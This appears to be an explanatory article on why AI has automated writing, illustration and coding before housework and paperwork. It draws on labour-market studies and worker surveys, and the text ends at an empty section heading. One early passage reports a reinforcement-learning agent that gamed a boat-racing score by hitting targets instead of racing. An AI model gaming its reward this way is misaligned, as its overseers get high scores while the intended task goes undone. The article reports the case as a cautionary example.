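# Training data, human preferences and the order in which AI automates work

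## What is the order of automation, and why does it look backwards?

The order of automation is the sequence in which tasks pass from people to machines. It became a subject of public argument in the 2020s, when AI systems learned to write poems and paint landscapes on request while people still did their own laundry. Many would have preferred the opposite order. The best-known version of this complaint is a post on X from 29 March 2024 by Joanna Maciejewska, a fantasy and science-fiction author based in Virginia. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," Maciejewska wrote, explaining that this would leave time for art and writing, and objected that AI was doing the creative work instead. The post drew nearly three million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*.

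A day later Maciejewska explained that the post was a wish for AI to take over "those tasks we hate", such as taxes, and not a request for a laundry robot. Preparing a tax return does not require a robot, so the slow progress of robotics cannot be the whole explanation. English (2026) made a similar complaint in *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot*, arguing that the inventions that did the most for ordinary people took over unpaid work, and that another one is overdue. In 2025 Americans still spent an average of about 43 minutes a day preparing food and cleaning up afterward, and another 10 on laundry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*. Women spent more than three times as long on laundry as men.

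### Tasks, exposure and two ways of learning

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as reconciling a batch of invoices. An occupation is a set of tasks, and machines usually take over some of them rather than all. Most of the research on this subject draws its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which holds about 18,000 to 19,000 task descriptions. Automation means that a machine does a task with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person who still does or directs the task. The two often occur in the same job. For example, an accountant's software might match every invoice to a payment, which is automation, and then help the accountant investigate the mismatches, which is augmentation.

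Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do a task or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes one widely used measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which counts a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. An occupation can therefore score high on exposure even if the people in it still work as they did ten years ago.

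Today's AI systems get their abilities mainly from two kinds of training. In the first, pretraining, developers gather an enormous amount of existing text and train the model to predict it, piece by piece. After each guess, an algorithm compares the guess with what the human author wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right answer becomes slightly more likely next time. Over trillions of guesses, the model picks up grammar, facts and style, because all of these help it to predict. Image generators learn in a related way from pictures and their captions. A model can learn to write sonnets this way without anyone writing down the rules, as long as people have already written a great many sonnets.

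Reinforcement learning works by practice. The system tries a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system toward whatever scored well. This depends less on old records because the system produces its own examples, but it needs somewhere to practise and a score that matches what the designers want. *Why AI Can't Do Your Laundry* (Dalvi, 2025) describes a system that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and earned a high score by knocking over targets instead of completing the race. Dalvi adds that a robot that learned to make tea by the same method might break cups and spill hot water while earning a good score.

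### What earlier machines took first

The present order looks backwards partly because it is roughly the reverse of the earlier one. Earlier machines automated physical work and repetitive clerical work, but not writing or drawing.

Laundry is the best example, since machines took over much of it generations ago. In 1900, 98% of American households used a scrubboard, according to *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005). Doing the laundry meant carrying water to the stove, heating it over wood or coal, scrubbing, rinsing, wringing and hanging out the clothes, then ironing them with flatirons that needed constant reheating. The paper's evidence on time saved comes from a study of twelve farm wives in 1945 and 1946, which reported on one of them, a Mrs Verett, in detail. Washing a 38-pound load took her about four hours before her house had electrical equipment and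 41 minutes after. Ironing it fell from four and a half hours to one and three quarters, and the distance she walked to do the wash, measured by pedometer, fell from 3,181 feet to 332. One woman is a small sample, but her "by hand" method already included a gas-powered washing machine, so the savings over a scrubboard would probably have been larger.

It is less clear whether this gave anyone free time. Greenwood and colleagues cite a fall in the average household's cooking, cleaning and laundry from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. The economist Valerie Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) uses thousands of old time diaries and finds much less change. It estimates that women of prime working age did only about six hours a week less in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve less by 2005, while men's hours rose by thirteen. Ramey counted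 more kinds of work, including child care, shopping and household management, which explains part of the disagreement. By the 1960s housewives were spending less time on food and clothes than housewives in the 1920s, and more on the rest. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) offers two possible reasons why appliances saved so little time overall: they may have replaced servants, and standards of cleanliness may have risen as the machines arrived. Ramey's diaries are the better evidence on total hours, but even so, a machine now does the scrubbing. As Dalvi observes, the human share of laundry has shrunk largely to moving clothes from place to place and pressing buttons.

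In factories, machines took over repetitive handling and assembly, and are still doing so. Firms installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). In offices, software took over calculation, filing and call routing.

This older order depended on what engineers could build machines to do, not on what people wanted automated. Some of the work they automated was drudgery, but some of it was people's livelihood. English points out that the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in early nineteenth-century England, were often skilled craftspeople defending a trade they had spent years learning. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Schaal summarises, found that each additional industrial robot per thousand American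 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

### Rules, and the tasks nobody could write rules for

The standard account of which tasks computers could automate comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). It calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The Jacquard loom of 1801, arguably the first digital computer in this sense, wove whatever pattern its operator had punched onto cards. Bookkeeping, working a till, connecting telephone calls and lifting a windscreen into place on an assembly line are all largely routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are not. Most adults can do both, but no one could state the rules for doing them. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this difficulty: "We can know more than we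 can tell."

Their model is short. Write R for routine labour, N for non-routine labour and C for computers. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Computers are added to routine labour, so a computer can replace a routine worker outright, and the total is multiplied by non-routine labour. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and the wage for routine work falls with their price. Each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable because it has more routine output to work with. For example, faster searches of case law benefit a lawyer but not the clerk who used to do them.

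American job data from 1960 to 1998 fit this well. The amount of routine work people did began to fall in the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The shift was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and sped up in every decade after that. It also appeared among workers at all levels of education, so a better-educated workforce does not explain it.

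Autor and colleagues credit the computer scientist Herbert Simon with observing that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine that can't handle unpredictable conditions can still do a job if people make the conditions predictable. A washing machine works because nothing unexpected happens inside its sealed drum. Folding is harder to automate because it happens outside the drum, where every garment lands differently and fixed rules can't cover all the variation.

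On this account, creative work should have been among the last to be automated. Autor and colleagues wrote that tasks demanding creativity or complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they identified the need for explicit instructions as the constraint. They mentioned pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, in a footnote, as a technology under development that had played little part so far. Most of what happened next came from that kind of software. A programmer who cannot state the rules for reading a scrawled cheque can still collect a million cheques labelled with the correct amounts and let a system learn from them. Where this works, examples replace explicit rules, and tasks differ enormously in how many examples they leave behind. Poems are written down, for instance, while the way a hand grips a wet plate usually goes unrecorded.

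Robotics researchers had noticed long before this that what is hard for people is often not what is hard for machines. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, describes an order but doesn't explain it. A common explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over millions of years, while evolution has had hardly any time to shape our ability to do algebra. The paradox also fits only half of Maciejewska's complaint. Laundry is hard for machines, as Moravec described, but a tax return is abstract, rule-bound work, which should be easy for them according to the paradox.

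### The claim that data sets the pace

*Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others*, published by the World Economic Forum in August 2025, is among the bluntest statements of the claim that data decides the order of automation. The article, which the Forum does not present as its own view, argues that AI takes over a task faster when there is more data to learn from, and that most people are completely wrong to expect the task's complexity to set the pace. Its main example compares writing code with driving a car. Most people would call coding harder, and self-driving had a long head start: in 1987 the engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a Mercedes van drive itself along a German motorway at 96 kilometres an hour, whereas the article dates the era of language models from about 2013. Language models still overtook self-driving cars, which the article attributes to the data available. GitHub,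 a site where programmers store and share code, has at least 28 million public projects for a model to study, while a new self-driving company would need thousands of hours of varied driving data, and some kinds of accident are so rare that there may never be enough recordings of them.

Dalvi had applied the same reasoning to housework a few months earlier. Dalvi argues that people use the internet to share their knowledge and passions, and that nobody seems to post first-person footage of washing up with data on their muscle movements. If that is right, it explains the complaint. People record only what they enjoy or are proud of, so a system that learns from the records learns the enjoyable tasks first, even though nobody chose that outcome.

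This explanation is plausible, but comparing coding with driving is a weak test of it because the two differ in much more than the supply of examples. A program that fails can run again a minute later, while a car that fails may kill someone, and that difference alone could have produced the same order. According to the article, industries with plenty of data "could have" AI adoption rates of around 60 to 70%, against less than 25% for those without, but it gives no source for either figure and leaves unclear whether they are measurements or guesses. Adoption also depends on what firms choose to use, which can lag far behind what AI can do. The article also treats quite different shortages as one. Construction firms keep so few digital records that there is little to learn from, while hospitals keep a great many that privacy law and incompatible systems make inaccessible.

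The claim also needs splitting up, because "data sets the pace" can mean at least three things:

1. Data is necessary. AI does not take over a task without a large stock of recorded examples of it.
2. Data is sufficient. Once the stock exists, automation follows.
3. Data decides the order among feasible tasks. Of the tasks that machines could do at a given time, and that cost and law would allow, the ones with the most recorded examples go first.

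Automation does not always require data. Washing machines and payroll programs work without having learned from examples. The claim that data is necessary is more plausible for systems that learn, but reinforcement learning weakens it even there, since a system with a good place to practise can make up for a shortage of records. Practice attempts are data too, but if data includes anything a system learns from, the claim means only that a learning system has to learn from something.

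The claim that data is sufficient for automation is much stronger, and a single well-recorded task that people still do by hand year after year would disprove it. Office paperwork is the obvious place to look for such a task, because businesses keep so many invoices and tax forms.

The claim about order bears directly on Maciejewska's complaint. If it is true, anyone willing to pay for recordings of the tasks people hate could get those tasks automated sooner. But it is hard to test, because tasks with many recorded examples tend to have other advantages. They already happen on a computer, and mistakes in them are often easy to find and fix. Programming has all of these advantages. Schaal, scoring the whole O\*NET list for how automatable each task is in principle, treats the abundance of data as one of four factors, beside tacit knowledge, how much people vary in skill, and how efficiently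 the human brain handles the task compared with a neural network. A fair test would compare tasks that are alike in most respects but differ in how much of them people have recorded. A better test would take a case in which someone created the missing data and check whether the task was then automated sooner.

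## Which work has AI taken over so far?

AI has taken over some paid writing, translation and illustration, and it does a growing share of programming. In most other office work it assists people, and in most physical work outside factories it neither replaces nor assists them. When people call a job "automated", they often mean only that the workers in it now use AI. But AI that assists one person can also replace another. For example, when a shopkeeper starts drafting product descriptions with ChatGPT, the copywriter who used to sell those descriptions to the shop loses that work.

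The dates below are rough. They mark when ordinary customers could first get useful results, usually some years after researchers could.

| Kind of work | When machines became useful at it | What machines do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 1960s, in factories | Replace people in fixed, repetitive motions; do neither in most homes and on most building sites |
| Clerical work | 1960s for calculation and records; from 2023 for reading and drafting documents | Mostly assist, with signs of weaker hiring of young people |
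| Translation | 2016, when Google Translate adopted neural networks | Replace people on ordinary documents, assist on harder ones |
| Programming | 2021 for finishing lines of code; 2025 for whole tasks | Assist experienced programmers and replace some work that beginners did |
| Illustration | 2022 | Replace people on small commissions, assist on larger ones |
| Copywriting | Late 2022 | Replace people on short, standard texts, assist on the rest |
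| Customer support | From 2023 for free conversation | Replace people on simple queries, assist on the rest |

This order is slightly less perverse than the complaint about laundry suggests. Free machine translation was usable years before the public could ask a chatbot for a poem, and programmers had an AI tool a year before image generators became popular. But the recent entries include no housework, and the two creative trades are among those where replacement is easiest to see.

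### Freelancers after ChatGPT

The earliest measurements come from freelance websites, where clients can react at once. A client who needs less writing can post fewer jobs on Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, while an employer has to decide whether to dismiss a writer.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou made one of the first estimates of ChatGPT's effect on freelancers, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. They compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT could affect, such as writing, with freelancers in less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that jobs and earnings in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT, and so attributes any new gap between them to ChatGPT. The exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs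 and earned about 5% less per month. Freelancers who did image work had similar losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. A strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses, and the best may have lost more.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted the jobs that clients posted and found much larger effects than Hui and colleagues did. Postings for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT's release relative to jobs that need more manual-intensive skills, and postings for image creation fell 17% after the image generators came out. Part of the difference between the studies may be that freelancers who lose one kind of job can take another, so they lose less work than the category does. The comparison would also overstate the loss if clients spent what they saved on writing on jobs in the comparison group, because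 postings for those jobs would have risen.

The evidence in both studies comes from the first months of tools much weaker than today's. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research that followed and estimates that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for AI-specific work rose.

A longer study, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. It found a smaller drop in demand, about 7% in the most exposed categories, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more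 useful. This is what one would expect if clients think anyone with a chatbot can now write acceptable copy and so hire the cheapest person. A tool that assists every freelancer can therefore still make the skilled ones worse off.

Raw counts look much worse. Vollna, a firm that tracks job postings, examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. These figures appear in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Upwork's managers have said that AI is hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Huxiu's examples of such work are translating an ordinary document, designing an event poster and making simple changes to a website. Entry-level projects fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026.

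However, these counts have no comparison group. The whole market shrank by 19.1% in that half-year, so only about ten percentage points of the entry-level decline are specific to beginners. AI probably caused some of the general decline too, but we can't tell how much from these counts.

There is also new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Within the same type of work and the same month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts, AI-related ones involved about 41% more hours. It is unclear how many of the freelancers who lost small writing jobs can get these larger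 projects.

Most of this research treats freelancers as one global pool, but Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, looks at Kenya, where many people earn a living by selling online work to clients abroad. Latif modelled how much AI would change four kinds of freelance work (writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development) and, separately, how much it would threaten the income from them. The model predicted large changes in all four but a smaller threat to income, partly because AI also speeds up the many unpaid tasks that freelancers do. In a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and 20 follow-up interviews, respondents confirmed that their work had changed and described fiercer competition. Their worry about losing work depended partly on whether they had adapted their skills and learned to use AI strategically. The sample is too small to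 measure how much work Kenya has lost, but the responses fit the Upwork pattern of more people competing with the same tools.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Freelancers are a small and unusual part of the workforce. The most detailed evidence on ordinary jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the measure from Eloundou and colleagues.

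Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the other three groups. The exposed occupations now employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others. That shortfall has grown from 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

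Employment rose about 6% across the whole sample over the period, and about 4% even in the most exposed group. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Base pay hardly changed. The decline includes software development and customer support, but it remains when the economists leave out computer occupations.

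Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to separate replacement from assistance. They used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models, which classify each exchange by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Working with the model had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. This is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is replacing people, because it is hard to see why a general slump in hiring would vary with how people use a chatbot.

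Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, as we would expect if AI first learns what people have already recorded. But this result is only weak support for that explanation, because it is no longer statistically significant after controlling for how many people in each occupation went to college.

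### Other explanations for the missing jobs

Education is the rival explanation that most weakens the case that AI reduced young people's employment. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, or something else may have hurt the market for educated workers. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates reduces the difference to 9 points, or to 6 in a second version of the sample, where it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect employment through education, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. They cannot tell from the data whether this is the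 case, and they treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. American rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and higher rates discourage hiring. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates affect employment overall and do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The August data support their argument. Some work that is sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, has little exposure to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity moves the estimate only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

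Timing is a harder problem. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT came out. If AI's effect on these jobs began with ChatGPT, it cannot have caused that earlier deterioration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that there was an earlier trend but argue that it was mostly the end of a boom. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 came afterward, and the decline continued after interest rates had begun to fall. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap to about 15 points in the ADP records, although Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using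 professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more.

The payroll sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. Among young workers between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and disagree most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. Young people in white-collar industries are probably doing worse, partly because of AI, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. Research reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimates the economic effects of AI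 in Denmark at less than 1%.

Machines can take over a good deal of work with only small effects on employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using data on American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before chatbots became common. Software that files expense reports takes over one task and leaves the worker more time for the others, while a customer-service chatbot covers most of what the worker does. The paper estimates that an occupation whose average task exposure to AI is one standard deviation higher loses about 14.5% of its share of a firm's jobs over five years. If the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, the occupation gains back about 7.5%. Firms that adopt AI also grow faster and hire more people, which offsets most of the remaining loss.

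OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that customers may want a human, or institutions may need someone to hold accountable, even when a machine can do most of a job's tasks. The number of people in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to which of its tasks machines now do.

### What people hand over

Usage records give more direct evidence of which tasks people use AI for. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) reports that studies of conversations with Claude find most use in software development and writing, while a study of Microsoft's Copilot finds mostly information work. People also use AI for far less of each occupation's work than estimates of its abilities would predict. But a chat log may not show whether a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot about an invoice relies on it every day or is trying it once.

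Lee and colleagues looked for a clearer sign of commitment in "skill" files on GitHub, which give an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps toward a goal) written instructions for a recurring task. After removing duplicates and files unrelated to work, they matched the remaining files, roughly 888,000, by similarity of meaning to nearly 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. The resulting pattern of delegation differs sharply from older forecasts of which occupations computers would take over, and it matches measures of what AI can technically do more closely than it matches chatbot use. Delegation rises with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that need a master's degree or more. The decline may occur because such work is hard to specify in advance or because well-paid professionals can choose not to write it down.

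GitHub users are mostly technical early adopters, so these files reflect programmers' views of what is worth automating more than those of nurses or clerks. The files also record only that someone intended to delegate a task, not how well the agent did it.

Workers also use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation, and some of these tasks become a regular part of their work, according to OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). When a manager uses AI to make charts that an analyst used to make, the analyst loses a task, but in records of the manager's use this looks like assistance.

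AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. People remain heavily involved. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they have started building tools to keep track of it. Most firms are probably well behind, because Anthropic makes the agents and has reorganised itself around them, but it is a useful case because neither access to AI nor willingness to use it was an obstacle.

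### Whole projects, from brief to finished work

A worker who uses AI for part of a job may still have to fix or finish what it produces. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, avoids this problem by giving agents entire freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's is at least as good.

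When the benchmark launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or 6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, less than a year later, the best score was 15.8%, or about 38 projects, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The 2025 conclusion that AI could do almost no complete freelance work is therefore out of date, although the best agent in July still fell short on more than four projects in five. The best score is probably higher now, because a newer version of the model came out in November with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

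Agents also fall short on the work of a permanent employee. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's recurring tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

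The two tests differ in how much information they give the agent at the start. A freelance project needs a fairly complete brief because the client is hiring a stranger, while Epoch's tasks require the model to gather the context itself. This may be why small freelance contracts disappeared before salaried jobs did. It also means that an agent that succeeds on the index cannot necessarily run an office.

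### How far the order can be trusted

The order in which AI appears to have taken over work partly reflects what economists can measure. Upwork records every contract, so a fall in demand for posters shows up within months. Nobody keeps such records of washing dishes, or of a secretary who now spends an hour less on letters. Illustration and copywriting may therefore look further ahead of clerical work than they are. Missing records can't explain the much wider gap between these kinds of work and housework, because people would know if they had robots that could do their laundry.

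The order in which AI has taken over work fits the claim that well-recorded tasks go first, but it can't show that data is the reason. The work AI has most clearly taken over also comes in small pieces with complete instructions, and mistakes in it do little harm. Bookkeeping is a useful exception because people still do much of it, even though companies keep plenty of records of it.

Contracts, payrolls and chat logs also don't show whether the people who used to do these tasks were glad to give them up. A translator may be happy to lose instruction manuals but unhappy to lose novels, and both appear in the figures as one fewer translation job.

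## Which tasks do people want to hand off, and does AI development follow their wishes?

In surveys, office workers most want to hand off record-keeping and scheduling, and householders most want to hand off cleaning. AI development follows these wishes only loosely. Office workers are slightly keener to automate the tasks AI can do than the tasks it can't, so the complaint that AI is taking the wrong work first is overstated. But the link is weak, so workers' wishes have probably had little influence on the order in which AI automates tasks.

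### What office workers want automated

The most detailed evidence on paid work comes from WORKBank, a database that Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) describe in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. It records how 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks between January and May 2025. The researchers took the tasks from O\*NET and kept only those done on a computer at least monthly, which excludes housework and nearly all manual work. Participants rated only tasks from their own occupation that they had done before.

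Participants first described their working day aloud in a short interview. For each task, they then said how worried they would be about their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside. Next, they rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The earlier questions reminded people of what they might lose, and without that reminder their answers would probably have been more enthusiastic.

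Workers gave 46.1% of the tasks an average score above 3, meaning they favoured automating them. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. When workers gave a task at least a 3, the most common reason, chosen 69% of the time, was that automating it would free time for more valuable work. About 47% of the time, they said the task was repetitive or tedious.

Tax preparers gave automating the scheduling of client appointments the maximum score of 5, and payroll clerks gave 4.6 to correcting past errors in people's pay. About half of the twenty most wanted automations involve keeping, storing or backing up records. Nine of the twenty least wanted are tasks done by editors, graphic designers, and producers and directors. Editors gave 1.6 to writing text, and graphic designers gave 1.78 to creating designs. Across arts, design and media, workers favoured automating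 only 17.1% of tasks. One art director was willing to let AI help sort the photographs from a shoot but wanted "no content creation" from it.

So far this fits Joanna Maciejewska's wish for AI to do the laundry and the taxes and leave the art alone, but the bottom of the list also includes work that looks dull to an outsider. Librarians rated cataloguing books 1.67, and accountants rated preparing and examining financial records 1.75. Some of these workers may enjoy the task or want to keep control of it, and others may fear for their jobs. Across all tasks, desire for automation was lower where workers enjoyed the task more (a correlation of −0.28) and where they worried more about job loss (−0.22).

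People who did the same task often disagreed about it. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for workers' age, income, experience, attitudes to AI and similar traits, and then splits the remaining variation in two. The part that lies between tasks has a variance of 0.066, and the rest has a variance of 1.254. The share that depends on the task is therefore

0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05,

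or 5%. Who was answering often mattered more. For example, workers in the highest income bracket wanted automation about 0.7 points more than those in the lowest, other things equal. The share rises to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had chosen these because workers agreed about them and rated them far from the average, so much of the increase is built in. WORKBank also has, on average, no more than about eight ratings per task. It is a reasonable guide to broad kinds of work, but a poor one to whether a particular task belongs in the top twenty.

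Many workers did not expect to hand a task over entirely, even to a capable AI. Shao and colleagues also used a five-step scale of human involvement, from none to continuous. An equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly chose continuous involvement. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they chose less. Shao and colleagues treat these answers as wishes, but they asked how much collaboration would be "needed" to do the task effectively, so a worker who answered "a lot" may have doubted the AI rather than wanted to stay involved.

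### The four zones

To compare what workers wanted with what AI could do, Shao and colleagues recruited 52 AI researchers and practitioners. At least two of them rated each task for how far existing AI systems could carry it out. Dividing the tasks by both ratings gives four zones:

| | Workers want it automated | Workers don't want it automated |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts rate AI as capable** | "Green Light": 43.1% of tasks | "Red Light": 31.6% |
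| **Experts rate AI as not yet capable** | "R&D Opportunity": 12.7% | "Low Priority": 12.6% |

Green Light tasks are the obvious candidates for automation, while the people who do Red Light tasks may resist having them automated. The R&D Opportunity Zone is a natural place to look for research topics or for data worth creating. The left-hand column adds up to about 56%, more than the 46.1% given earlier, so the zones must use a slightly lower cut-off for wanting automation.

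The rank correlation between desire and capability was 0.17, a weak positive link. A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the tasks by desire and by capability puts them in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. As the table shows, workers wanted to automate about 58% of the tasks that experts thought AI could do, and about 50% of the tasks that experts thought it couldn't.

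The correlation of 0.17 is positive, whereas it would be negative if AI were systematically taking over the work people most want to keep. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because both sets of ratings are noisy and noise pulls a correlation toward zero. However, a positive correlation doesn't show that developers considered workers' wishes, since it could also arise if people become more willing to hand over a task once they have seen AI do it well.

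The capability ratings are nearly two years old, and they were generous in one respect. Experts put about three quarters of the tasks on the capable side, yet agents failed at nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects when it launched that October. The experts may have been picturing a usable attempt at a task rather than work that a client would pay for. Agents have improved a good deal since then, so many tasks have probably moved from the bottom row of the table to the top. These would include both tasks that people want to hand off and tasks that they don't, so the correlation may have risen or fallen.

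Users' own estimates are more recent but less reliable. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users. About a third thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, and another 18% thought it could handle more. So about half thought AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks, which is a slightly weaker claim than the title's. People who choose to use Claude are also likely to think well of it.

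### Where the money, research and use have gone

Start-ups' products are another way to check whether AI development follows workers' wishes. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies to the tasks their products were meant for. The companies were all funded by Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in very young firms. Shao and colleagues report that 41.0% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers don't want automation, and call this a critical mismatch.

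That is hard to accept because those zones hold 44.2% of all the tasks in WORKBank. Companies that picked tasks at random would have landed there slightly more often than these did. The number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones. The start-ups seem to have been indifferent to what workers want, which is less alarming than if they had worked against it.

The founders' narrow interests are stronger evidence of a mismatch. The five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis. Programming is unusually well recorded, so this pattern fits the claim that the availability of data determines how quickly AI automates a task. But founders of software companies also know these jobs well, so a simpler explanation is that they build for people like themselves, and the pattern doesn't rule this out.

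Researchers came somewhat closer than companies to what workers want. The tasks matched to 1,222 papers on AI agents were more concentrated in the R&D Opportunity Zone, where workers want help that AI couldn't yet give. But the three tasks with the most papers all belonged to computer scientists and programmers. These counts are rough because a language model matched both companies and papers to tasks using short descriptions.

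Usage looks much further from workers' wishes. The ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation made up only 1.26% of the use of Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. This figure reflects who had started using Claude more than which tasks AI could do. Early users were mostly doing software development and writing, and some of the occupations near the top of the list are small. A tax preparer who wants to stop scheduling appointments doesn't appear in the figures until they try Claude.

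### Is AI taking the enjoyable tasks?

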